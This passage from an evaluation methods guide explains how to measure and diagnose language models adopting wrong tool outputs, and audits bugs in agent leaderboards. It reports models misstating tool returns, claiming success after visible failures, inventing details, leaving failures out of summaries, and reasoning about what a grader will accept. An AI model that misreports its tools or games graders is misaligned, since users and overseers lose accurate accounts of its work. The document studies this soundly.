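With *k* items and *R* runs of each, the variance of the measured rate is

*B*/*k* + *W*/(*kR*)

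*B* is the variance in adoption probability between items, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs reduce only the second term.

In an invented example, a model adopts the wrong return 70% of the time on half the possible items and 10% on the other half. Its overall rate is 40%, *B* is 0.09 and *W* is 0.15.

| Design | Trials | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|
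| 100 items, one run each | 100 | ±9.6 |
| 100 items, ten runs each | 1,000 | ±6.4 |
| 1,000 items, one run each | 1,000 | ±3.0 |

An evaluator who treats the ten runs of each item as independent items would report a margin of error of ±3.0 points, when the correct margin is ±6.4. Even an unlimited number of runs on the 100 items would leave a margin of ±5.9.

In the sub-agent experiment by Yang and colleagues, the 14 models produced 22,680 document summaries to grade when the sub-agent summaries had a false main claim. The average adoption rate was 40.1%. If the graded summaries were independent, the margin would be about ±0.6 points. But they all concern the same 45 documents, and the reported interval is much wider, from 31.9% to 48.5%.

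Different items can also be related. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent found at least one false difference between the systems in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

The right margin of error also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the evaluator only wants to know how a model behaves on these 100 items, differences between them don't affect the margin, which is ±2.4 points with ten runs of each item. To predict the model's behaviour on other items of the same kind, the evaluator has to include the variation between items.

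A cluster bootstrap accounts for related trials without a separate formula for each design. The evaluator draws items at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each drawn item together, and recalculates the rate. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies.

The procedure can also include uncertainty about the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers drew a new sample of the 82 papers, drew new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An evaluator testing tool-following would sample questions or documents instead of papers, and would still have to assume that the grader's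 error rates are the same for all of them.

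## Working out why a model followed or departed from a tool

A correctly calculated rate doesn't explain why the model behaved as it did. Suppose a calculator returns 418 for 17 × 24 in each of 100 trials. A model that can work out the product unaided answers 418 in 60 trials and the correct answer, 408, in 40, so its override rate is 60%. The table gives five possible explanations for those answers.

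| Explanation | What happened in the trial | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | The model had better grounds for its own 408 but gave the calculator's value | 418 |
| Reasonable reliance | The model had good grounds to think the calculator more reliable than its own working | 418 |
| Failure to notice | The model never compared 418 with anything | 418 |
| Silent correction | The model replaced 418 with 408 and didn't mention the difference | 408 |
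| False reporting | The model answered 408 and claimed that the calculator had returned it | 408 |

The explanations can overlap. A model may skip the comparison because it trusts the calculator, and it can make a false report with either answer, for example by answering 418 and claiming to have checked it. To tell the explanations apart, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, what it tells the user, or further trials.

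### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model sometimes misstated what a tool had returned. When a result was wrong or surprising, the model typically claimed that the tool had returned the expected value. In the case that Anthropic analysed, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose answer was 491, and the model said that the tool had returned 491.

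Anthropic's researchers first looked at the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that they associate with particular concepts. Some of the active features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model had meant to deceive.

They then computed an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the model's next token. The graph showed that the tool return activated a feature for numbers ending in 92, which pushed the model towards writing 492. It also showed that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question's description of the program, before it called the tool. That earlier computation had activated a feature for numbers ending in 91, which had a stronger influence. Anthropic concludes that the model wrote 491 because it drew on its earlier computation, not because it intended to deceive.

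Evidence from after the model wrote 491 complicates this account. Features linked to deception and mistakes were active. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a version of the model they had trained to describe internal activity in words. For the token after 491, the oracle described an assistant "attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer". When the researchers had the model continue the conversation in the user's role, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?". Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model recognised its report as false after making it.

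The main evidence against intent is the attribution graph. The timing is weaker evidence, because the card reports deception features after the false answer but doesn't establish that they were inactive before it. The other evidence is suggestive at best, because an activation oracle is a language model that can misdescribe what it reads, and a user might also ask "are you sure?" about a correct answer. A more direct test would suppress the feature for numbers ending in 91 and check whether the model then reported 492. The card describes no such test and doesn't report how often the model misreported tool results.

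### Three verdicts on one transcript

An evaluator could score this transcript for correctness, tool-following or honest reporting, and each score would give a different assessment of the reply. The table compares the model's reply with three others it could have given.

| Reply after the tool returned 492 | Correct answer? | Followed the tool? | True report of the return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tool returned 491" | Yes | No | No |
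| "The tool returned 492" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The tool returned 492, but the answer is 491" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The answer is 491" | Yes | No | No report |

A model that always gave the reply in the top row would score 100% for correctness and have an adoption rate of 0%. A model that always disclosed the discrepancy would get the same scores, but only its users would learn that the tool is faulty. A user who receives the false report has the right number but will probably keep using a broken tool.

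The tool-following verdict also depends on what the grader can read. The final message reports that the tool returned 491 and gives 491 as the answer, so a grader with only that message will record that the model followed the tool, even though the log shows that it didn't.

Even whether an answer is correct depends on the task. If the user wants to know what a program prints because they are looking for a bug, the correct answer is 492, not 491.

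### Whether later models still do it

The evidence on later Claude models is indirect. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi reviews the system card for the next Opus model and concludes that hallucinations and misleading claims about earlier actions had become less frequent in some cases but hadn't gone away. The review also mentions that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, once wrote an elaborate report after a tool returned nothing.

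Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) has no separate section on misrepresented tool results, but three of its tests measure related behaviour. One uses 500 prompts that ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tool for doing so. Opus 4.8 was the least likely of the models compared to invent a result. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is unfair, however, because Anthropic built the test from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had invented results. Opus 4.6 would therefore look worse than later models even if the later models were no better in general.

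In another test, the model has to compute a statistic from data that contain broken measurements. In some versions, the existing code mishandles them, for example by counting them as zero. The main failure is that a model notices the problem and reports the resulting number anyway. Opus 4.5 did this especially often, while Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to report a false number.

For the third test, Anthropic gave models the transcript of a coding session that had partly failed and asked them to summarise the work. Opus 4.8 left out important failures in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview.

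These results suggest that reporting has become more honest. But Anthropic describes the last two tests as relatively simple and less predictive of behavior in long sessions, where such failures are most likely. None of the three tests recreates a case where a tool returns a wrong value and the model has already computed the right one, so Opus 4.8 might still replace its correct 492 with the tool's 491.

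### Correct answers after a wrong return

Silent correction is common when later tool calls work. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, began with runs in which an agent had successfully answered a HotpotQA question. The researchers replaced one tool return that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue from that point with accurate returns. They tested three models and six kinds of alteration across 3,175 runs.

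The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, it did so without explicitly acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, so nearly two-thirds of the correct answers came without an acknowledgement.

GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases, compared with 71–78% for Llama-3.3-70B. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when fluently written evidence was wrong.

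An agent can recover silently without spotting the error. A later search may have supplied the right fact, so the agent never had to reject the altered one. The agent may also have known the answer from memory. Or it may have recognised the error but seen no reason to mention it. An evaluator could separate the first two possibilities by ending tool access right after the altered return. If the agent still answers correctly, it didn't need the later searches.

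The 87.5% figure also reflects favourable conditions. Every run started from a success, so the study left out questions that the agents couldn't answer even with working tools. The later tool returns were also accurate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o did far worse when every search result was wrong than when only the first was.

### Mentioning a conflict without warning the user

The opposite pattern, in which a model notices a problem and gives the wrong answer anyway, appears in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Of the 25,659 final answers that adopted a planted error in the search or code tasks, only 1,085 (4.2%) warned the user that the tool might be unreliable.

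Two-thirds of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 727 of its 1,364 adopting search answers (53.3%). Without that model, the overall share falls to 1.5%. GPT-5.4-nano gave no warnings in either task.

Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning attached to the final response in runs with plausible errors to find out whether the models had noticed anything wrong. The table shows results for the four models with the most readable reasoning in the code task, and for two of them in the search task. The percentages cover only runs in which the model adopted the tool's output and its reasoning was readable.

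| Model and task | Readable reasoning | Mentions a conflict | Mentions the correct value | Warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think, code | 355 of 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, code | 173 of 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, code | 499 of 544 | 13.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, code | 368 of 439 | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 731 of 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
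| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 670 of 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |

Failure to notice the error can't explain most of the cases where the Qwen models adopted the tool's result in the code task. The larger model mentioned a conflict in 166 of 173 runs and warned the user in 12, so in at least 154 runs it mentioned a conflict without warning the user. Some of these mentions were about formatting or rounding, but the models also wrote down the correct value in about two-thirds or more of the runs.

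This evidence doesn't establish overtrust, however. The prompt told the models to use the code executor, and a model that finds two different values may reasonably decide that the arithmetic mistake was its own. Yang and colleagues also counted mentions of the correct value whether or not the model endorsed it, so a mention doesn't show that the model believed the value.

With search results, the model may more often fail to notice a conflict, since 40% to 50% of the traces mention none. But in many of these runs, the model can't answer the question on its own, so if every search result agrees, there may be no conflict to notice. To measure failure to notice, the evaluator should look only at questions that the model answers correctly without the tool.

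The human check of the conflict labels covered only the Qwen models' search runs, so the grader's accuracy is unknown for the code task, which produced the figures of 88% and 96%.

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the error inside three open models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell correct returns from altered ones using the models' internal activity just after the code executor's first return. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.993 for each model, meaning that it scored a random altered return higher than a random correct one at least 99.3% of the time.

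So the models' internal activity differed when a return was wrong, even if they went on to accept it. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Half of the altered numbers also had the wrong sign, which may be easier to detect than a wrong size.

The researchers then tried to change the models' behaviour by adding the average difference between the two kinds of activity as the models wrote. This generally reduced adoption, which suggests that the difference can influence the answer. For Qwen3-30B, adding a small amount lowered adoption and raised accuracy when returns were wrong, without reducing accuracy when they were correct. For GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, adoption fell without a similar gain in accuracy. Adding the largest amount made all three models less accurate even when returns were correct.

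### What reasoning traces and summaries can prove

If a model answers 418 after writing "the executor gives 418, but I get 408", it didn't simply fail to notice the discrepancy, but this doesn't establish why it chose 418. If the trace continues "the executor is more reliable than my arithmetic", that is better evidence of reasonable reliance, although the model might have given the same answer without that sentence. An evaluator can test this by removing or reversing the sentence and letting the model continue from there repeatedly. If the answer stays the same in nearly every run, the sentence probably didn't determine it.

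The absence of such a sentence proves much less. In the 491/492 case, the model worked out the answer while reading the question, before writing anything. A trace with no calculation could therefore come from a model that never checked the tool or from one that already had the answer.

Training can also make traces less reliable, because a model rewarded for what its reasoning says may learn to write reasoning that earns a reward, whether or not it reflects how the model reaches its answers. thezvi notes that an error exposed the reasoning to this kind of pressure in 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7, and that earlier Claude models had the same problem. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflected its subsequent behaviour well, but that wouldn't justify trusting another model's traces.

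Summaries of a model's reasoning are weaker evidence because they can leave out the relevant sentence. The GPT models in the table above mention a conflict far less often than the Qwen models, but Yang and colleagues had only summaries of the GPT models' reasoning. We can't tell whether the GPT models detected fewer conflicts or the summaries left out mentions of them.

Missing summaries also add uncertainty about how many runs mention a conflict. Only 3 of Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's 214 adopting code runs have readable summaries, and 2 of those mention one. The true share of the 214 could be anywhere from about 1% (2 ÷ 214) to over 99% (213 ÷ 214).

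Traces can reveal a motive that the evaluator hadn't considered. Anthropic found that in roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what a grader would accept instead of what the task was meant to achieve. In some of these episodes, its assumptions about the grader led it to give an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. A model in a test with planted errors might likewise give the tool's value because it expects the grader to want it, and its final answer would look like overtrust.

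### Claims after a tool visibly fails

A model that gives a misleading account after a silent error may have missed the error. That is less likely when the tool returns an explicit failure message. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what models claim after receiving such a message.

The researchers wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed. The failures were of five kinds: an unavailable web page or similar source, a missing attachment, a crashed program, a refused permission, and out-of-date data. Each model received the user's request and a fixed record of the failure, so differences in how models chose or retried tools couldn't affect the result. For each task, the researchers separately recorded what evidence a model would need to complete it honestly and what help it could still offer without that evidence.

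Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, which gave 3,600 responses. The baseline instructions were to give an accurate and helpful reply. Under the transparency instructions, the model also had to avoid claiming anything it hadn't observed or done, and to explain what had gone wrong. The third set, called an evidence contract, required separate fields for the status, evidence, limitation and next action.

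Human annotators looked for two main faults. "False success" is an unsupported claim that a task, check or other action succeeded. "Fabricated detail" is specific content, such as a figure or quotation, that the model could have known only from evidence it never received.

| Measure | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success, all six models | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
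| Fabricated detail, all six models | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response, all six models | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |
| False success, Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| False success, Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| False success, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of false success under the baseline, but one added instruction reduced it from 34% to 3%. The model could evidently recognise and report most of these failures when told to, so its baseline replies don't show a lack of ability. The instruction may have made it pay more attention to the failures as well as report them more honestly.

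The user's wording appears to strongly affect the rate of false success. The tasks were split equally among a neutral request and four kinds of pressure: an expected answer, urgency, a forced choice, and a request to conceal the failure. Under the baseline, the first three models tested had a false success rate of 85.0% on forced-choice tasks and near zero on the neutral, urgent and expected-answer ones. Forced-choice tasks made up a fifth of the total, so they contributed 17 of the 28.5 percentage points in those models' average rate. Nearly all of the remaining 11.5 points must have come from requests to conceal the failure, which implies a rate of up to about 58% on those tasks.

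This looks different from the 491/492 case, in which a value the model had already computed displaced the tool's. Here, many false claims came when the user wanted an answer the evidence couldn't support. The comparison between kinds of pressure isn't controlled, however, because each kind had its own tasks, so forced-choice tasks might have produced more false claims for some other reason.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that their test contains no working tools. A model that always reported a failure could do well on it, so the test doesn't show whether the evidence contract would make models deny real successes. The annotators didn't know which instructions a model had received, but they could probably recognise the four fields. Zhu and colleagues report no check of whether a second annotator would have assigned the same labels.

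### Further trials that separate the explanations

Returning to the calculator, each pair of explanations for the same final answer calls for a different change to the experiment.

| Explanations | Change | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust or reasonable reliance | Show the model the calculator's record: right in 99% of past calls in one condition, 50% in the other | Reasonable reliance predicts much lower adoption at 50%. Overtrust predicts little change |
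| Overtrust or failure to notice | Get the model's own answer first, then show it next to the return | Failure to notice predicts much lower adoption. Overtrust predicts little change |
| Reasonable reliance or failure to notice | Plant an impossible value, such as −418 | Reasonable reliance predicts that the model rejects it. Failure to notice predicts that the model copies it |
| Silent correction or false reporting | After the final answer, ask what the calculator returned | A silent corrector says 418. A false reporter says 408 |

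Each of the other pairs has one explanation for 418 and one for 408, so the evaluator can tell them apart from the final answer. The exception is a false report that accompanies 418. If the model claims to have checked the product with a second call, the evaluator can look for that call in the log.

In the first trial, a sensible model that disagrees with the calculator should defer to it under one record and keep its own answer under the other. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time without the tool, and its errors are independent of the calculator's. When exactly one of them is right, the calculator is the right one in 92% of cases if its accuracy is 99%, but in only 10% if its accuracy is 50%. Yang and colleagues ran a weak version of this trial by adding reliability labels to search results. Adoption differed by less than 5 points between the "high" and "low" labels, which fits overtrust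 better than careful weighing. But a one-word label is much less informative than a record of past errors.

The evaluator should also compare items on which the model's own answer is stable with items on which it varies. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that tools could help when the model's belief was weak but could also overwrite strong, correct beliefs. The harm was concentrated where the model's support for its own answer exceeded the support it should expect from the tool. A model that relies on tools reasonably should follow them less often on items it answers correctly in all ten of ten runs.

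The second trial resembles the method of Liu and colleagues, who asked for a forced answer just before each tool call to find out the model's answer at that moment. Asking for this answer can also make the model less likely to change it, so the trial needs cases in which the calculator is right and the model's first answer is wrong. If the model keeps its own answer in those cases too, showing it that answer has made it less likely to change its answer rather than better at judging when the calculator is wrong. When Liu and colleagues tested a false message that an object was absent from an image, a sceptical prompt only partly restored the model's belief that the object was there, so inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation for that model.

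The impossible value in the third trial must be easy for the model to recognise as impossible. In the code task by Yang and colleagues, models adopted far fewer outputs with the wrong sign than with the right one, so they were evidently checking many of the outputs against something, even if only the expected sign.

The evaluator should ask the question in the fourth trial after the final answer, so that it can't influence that answer. The evaluator should also ask it when the calculator is right, to find out how often the model misreports an ordinary return. If the model does report 408, the evaluator can test the explanation from the 491/492 case in a further trial by replacing the calculator with a tool that returns a random four-digit code, which the model can't predict. If the false reports stop, the model was probably substituting an answer it had already computed. If they continue,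 it has trouble copying returns in general.

Combining the trials gives a rough breakdown of the original 60 answers. Suppose that showing the model its own 408 next to the tool's 418 cuts the number of 418 answers from 60 to 25, and that adding a record of the tool's 50% accuracy cuts it to 5. Failure to notice the discrepancy would then account for about 35 of the 60, reasonable reliance for 20 and overtrust for 5. Because answers vary from run to run, the evaluator should repeat every condition on the same items and check that the drops exceed the variation between identical runs.

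## Checking the evaluation pipeline and reporting the result

The code that runs, logs and grades the trials can also have bugs, which tend to produce a plausible number instead of a crash. An evaluator can plant errors correctly and control the sample, yet still publish a wrong rate because some trials never reached the grader.

### How half of an agent's trials went ungraded

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited two public leaderboards using only their published files. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a Princeton University team. It includes TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models with two agent programs: Tool-Calling, which is specific to this benchmark, and the Generalist, which works across several. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the airline's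 database, the Generalist's published accuracy was 30%, 13 points below Tool-Calling's.

The gap came from how the trials ended. TAU-bench grades a trial only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited, and the customer usually didn't reply with the signal. When that happened, the grader never checked the database, and the harness recorded the trial as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's trials but only 51% of the Generalist's.

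When Liu graded the missing trials under the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose to 43%, level with Tool-Calling's. Most of the increase came from tasks that only require looking something up. An agent passes these in TAU-bench whenever the database is unchanged, so even one that did nothing could pass. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. But the 23 previously ungraded trials that passed on those tasks all contain the required change, so the harness had recorded solved tasks as failures.

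The two programs may not be equal for every model. The Generalist scored lower than the other program with eight of the nine models before the regrading and with seven after it, though the gap was 3 points or less for five of those seven. Each model's Generalist result comes from only 40 to 82 trials.

The same fault could distort a tool-following test. If a model adopts 60% of wrong tool results, but the grader skips a random half of the trials and the harness records them as "not adopted", the measured adoption rate is 30%.

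### Misleading logs, costs and regraded scores

Liu also found the grader's actions in the agents' records. TAU-bench's grader works out the correct final state of the database by replaying a reference list of actions through the same software that the agent used. That software adds every action to one list, which HAL saved as the agent's actions. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the saved list contained the complete correct sequence. Anyone who used these saved lists to measure how often a model calls its tools would count the grader's calls as the model's.

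In some Generalist trials, the grader's actions come before the agent's closing message, so removing them only from the end of each list misses some. Liu first looked for them only at the end, and so wrongly counted 73 graded Generalist trials as ungraded. Liu later published a correction.

HAL also overstated the cost of many runs. Its logging software recorded some model requests twice, once for a library that passed the request on and once for the provider's own software, and HAL counted both. Of 134 runs, HAL listed 70 at exactly double the true cost and 46 at the correct cost. It listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 airline tasks at $149.98 when the true cost was $74.99, and either price is believable. Because the doubling affected only some runs, it distorted cost comparisons between agents.

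The second leaderboard belongs to τ²-bench, a related benchmark that lets users regrade stored trials with newer grading code. In its telecom test, regrading cut the scores of four files by 59 to 82 points. The regrading command identifies trials in which the agent worked without a simulated customer by checking for one agent name. The four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The command warned about each failed call but raised no error and still printed a score.

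Deliberate changes to the grading also changed scores. New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed the results of 77 of 800 stored trials, in both directions, and reversed the ranking of two models. The release notes listed the changes but didn't warn that old and new scores weren't comparable. A correct and well-publicised fix to the banking test moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

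### Proposed checks and the maintainers' response

Liu proposes five measures for leaderboards:

- Report the share of trials that reached the grader, and count the rest separately from failures.
- Count the cost of each model request once, and print the ratio between the total over all log entries and the total without duplicates. A ratio of exactly 2 is a sign of double counting.
- Label each logged action with its source: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
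- Name the grader and task versions behind every score, and publish the results that change on regrading. If too many replayed tool returns differ from the stored ones, the regrading should stop with an error.
- Put a list of known errors inside the data archive, because people who have already downloaded it may never see a notice on the website.

Liu reported the three HAL faults on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard dated 5 October. The notices say that the costs are too high, that the Generalist's scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the reference actions from the records. By 3 November, HAL's maintainers hadn't corrected the archived data or recalculated the costs. The τ²-bench maintainers hadn't replied or adopted a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault.

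Liu expects similar faults elsewhere because many benchmarks share these design features, but an audit of two leaderboards can't establish how common they are.

### What log inspection revealed

Before publishing the HAL leaderboard, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*) analysed 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find transcripts matching a written description. They searched for broken instructions, failed tool use, self-correction, attempts to verify results, obstacles in the environment, and cheating. They began with simple questions and refined them into detailed rules. For the web benchmark AssistantBench, for example, "failed tool use" meant that the same navigation action failed at least twice in a row and the agent did not change its approach.

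Several problems were not visible from the scores alone. On AssistantBench, agents came across the benchmark's answers online in eight cases, though some didn't use them. In an airline task, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget, which TAU-bench scores the same as a harmless failure. On three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. When an agent hit a rate limit and didn't report it, the harness recorded a wrong answer.

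The inspection also showed that a third airline program, which came with the official benchmark, gave models examples from the test. HAL had already spent about $1,000 on runs with it. HAL removed those results in December 2025, according to its results page, *TAU-bench Airline*.

People checked samples of the transcripts that Docent flagged and confirmed 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. They didn't measure how many cases Docent missed, so some problems may be more common than reported. The inspection also covered only agent programs specific to one benchmark, so it left out the Generalist's ungraded trials. Someone reading those trials might have missed the fault anyway, since a closing message looks like a normal ending.

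Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues later analyzed agent logs and identified errors in 25 of the 50 TAU-bench Airline tasks themselves, such as reference answers that contradict the airline's policy (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They had started with tasks that almost every agent had failed, and removing such tasks would raise the average even if the tasks were hard but had no errors. But the researchers also checked the suspected errors by hand, and HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks.

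### Five checks on the pipeline

An evaluator of tool-following can catch most of these faults with five checks, in this order:

1. Save each return exactly as it appeared in the model's input, together with the tool's original return and the source of every entry. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input and decision too. The evaluator can then compare the calls in the model's output with the tool events in the log. If the model wrote 420 calls and the log has 500 tool events, something else produced the other 80.
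2. Pass correct returns through the same alteration step that plants the errors. For the calculator, the step replaces 408 with 418 in an error trial and with 408 in a control trial. If the step also changes the format, for example by writing "418.0", the model may reject the value because of the decimal point. In that case, the model will also accept fewer correct returns in control trials than it does without the step. If a language model rewrites search results to plant errors, it should rewrite the control results as well but keep the correct answer.
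3. Include trials with known outcomes. The evaluator replaces the model with a script that always copies the tool's return, then with one that always gives the correct product. With planted errors, the measured adoption rates should be 100% and 0%. Other scripts should skip the tool, stop without an answer, or end the conversation in an unusual way. A script that solved an airline task and then exited as the Generalist did would usually have scored zero, which would have exposed HAL's fault in a handful of trials.
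4. Regrade a fixed set of stored trials whenever the grader changes, and count the changes in each direction, since they can cancel out in the average. The set should cover every mode and version of the harness. In τ²-bench's telecom test, a file from the agent that the command recognised kept its original score, so a set containing only that file would have missed the fault.
5. Read a random sample of transcripts from every outcome class, including trials that have no answer or never reached the grader. Thirty transcripts from a class have a 96% chance of including a fault that affects 10% of it.

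### What benchmark papers disclose

Many published results lack the information readers need to repeat such checks. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. In a separate test, they changed only the rules for scoring stored benchmark outputs, which moved scores by up to 20.9 points.

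*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, which grade a model's direct answers to fixed questions. Each paper scored 1 (disclosed), 0.5 (partly disclosed) or 0 (absent) in each of five fields. The table shows the mean scores.

| Field | Examples of what to disclose | Agent papers | Static papers |
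|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, list of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Agent program, tools, stopping rule | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Sampling method, date of the run | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent papers' mean is lower because of fields other than the harness field, mainly cost and the description of the benchmark. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, pulls the agent papers' mean down, but leaving it out lowers that mean slightly, to 0.36.

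A single auditor scored each paper in one pass, and some of the scores look inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper received half marks for model settings because it didn't name the software that ran its open model, but the AgentBench paper omitted the same information and received full marks. MBPP, a static coding benchmark, received full marks for reporting the compute used in training, while SWE-bench reported training time and received zero. If MBPP also received zero on this item, the static mean would fall to 0.59, which would still leave a clear gap.

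The sample is small, and the auditor scored two of the papers from their abstracts and code repositories because the full text failed to load. The audit also covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so later papers that use them may disclose more. A high score means only that a paper describes its evaluation fully, and the evaluation itself may still be faulty.

### A specimen report

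The example below reports a fictional test of one model on 500 multiplications, each with a deliberate calculator error. The first table accounts for every trial.

| Stage | Trials |
|---|---|
| Started (12 needed a repeat after a set-up failure) | 500 |
| Excluded: model never called the calculator | 62 |
| Excluded: calculator timed out | 13 |
| Excluded: planted value missing from the model's input | 5 |
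| Exposed | 420 |
| Graded | 420 |
| Label: tool's value | 252 |
| Label: correct value | 138 |
| Label: another value | 9 |
| Label: no answer (14 hit the token limit, 7 the time limit) | 21 |

The next table gives the rates with 95% confidence intervals. The corrected rates use the Rogan-Gladen formula. In a human check of pilot trials, the grader correctly labelled 95 of 100 adoptions and 98 of 100 non-adoptions.

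| Measure | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate (420 exposed trials) | 60.0% (55.3% to 64.7%) | 62.4% (56.5% to 68.3%) |
| Override rate (280 exposed trials on known items) | 50.0% (44.1% to 55.9%) | 51.6% (44.7% to 58.5%) |

Notes under the table would explain how to read these rates:

- A known item is one that the model answered correctly in at least 9 of 10 runs without the calculator.
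- The model gave the planted value in 15 of 5,000 runs without the calculator (0.3%).
- If all 21 trials without an answer had ended in adoption, the raw adoption rate would be 65.0%.
- With correct returns, the model answered 488 of 500 items correctly when the returns went through the alteration step, and 490 of 500 when they didn't.

The last table identifies what the evaluator tested and with which software.

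| Component | Version and checks |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A, version of 2 September 2026, on the developer's own service |
| Run | 14 to 16 September 2026, temperature 1.0, limit of 16,000 tokens, one run per item |
| Calculator | Version 2.3.1, no silent errors in 600 scripted requests before the run or 600 after it |
| Harness | Version 1.8.0, code commit 7f3a21c, container digest sha256:4be0… |
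| Grader | Model B, version of 11 August 2026, instructions version 4. Compared with version 3, 2 of 200 fixed trials changed to "tool's value" and 1 changed from it |
| Cost | 3.1 million tokens, with each request counted once |

The container digest identifies the environment's exact contents. A version tag is less reliable because a developer can later attach it to different contents. None of the eight agent papers in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit included a digest.

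The dates are necessary because a provider can replace a model without changing its name. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI did this with DeepSeek R1 on the day a newer version came out.

The evaluator should publish the logs and grading code along with the tables. Liu could regrade the Generalist's missing trials only because HAL had released its records.
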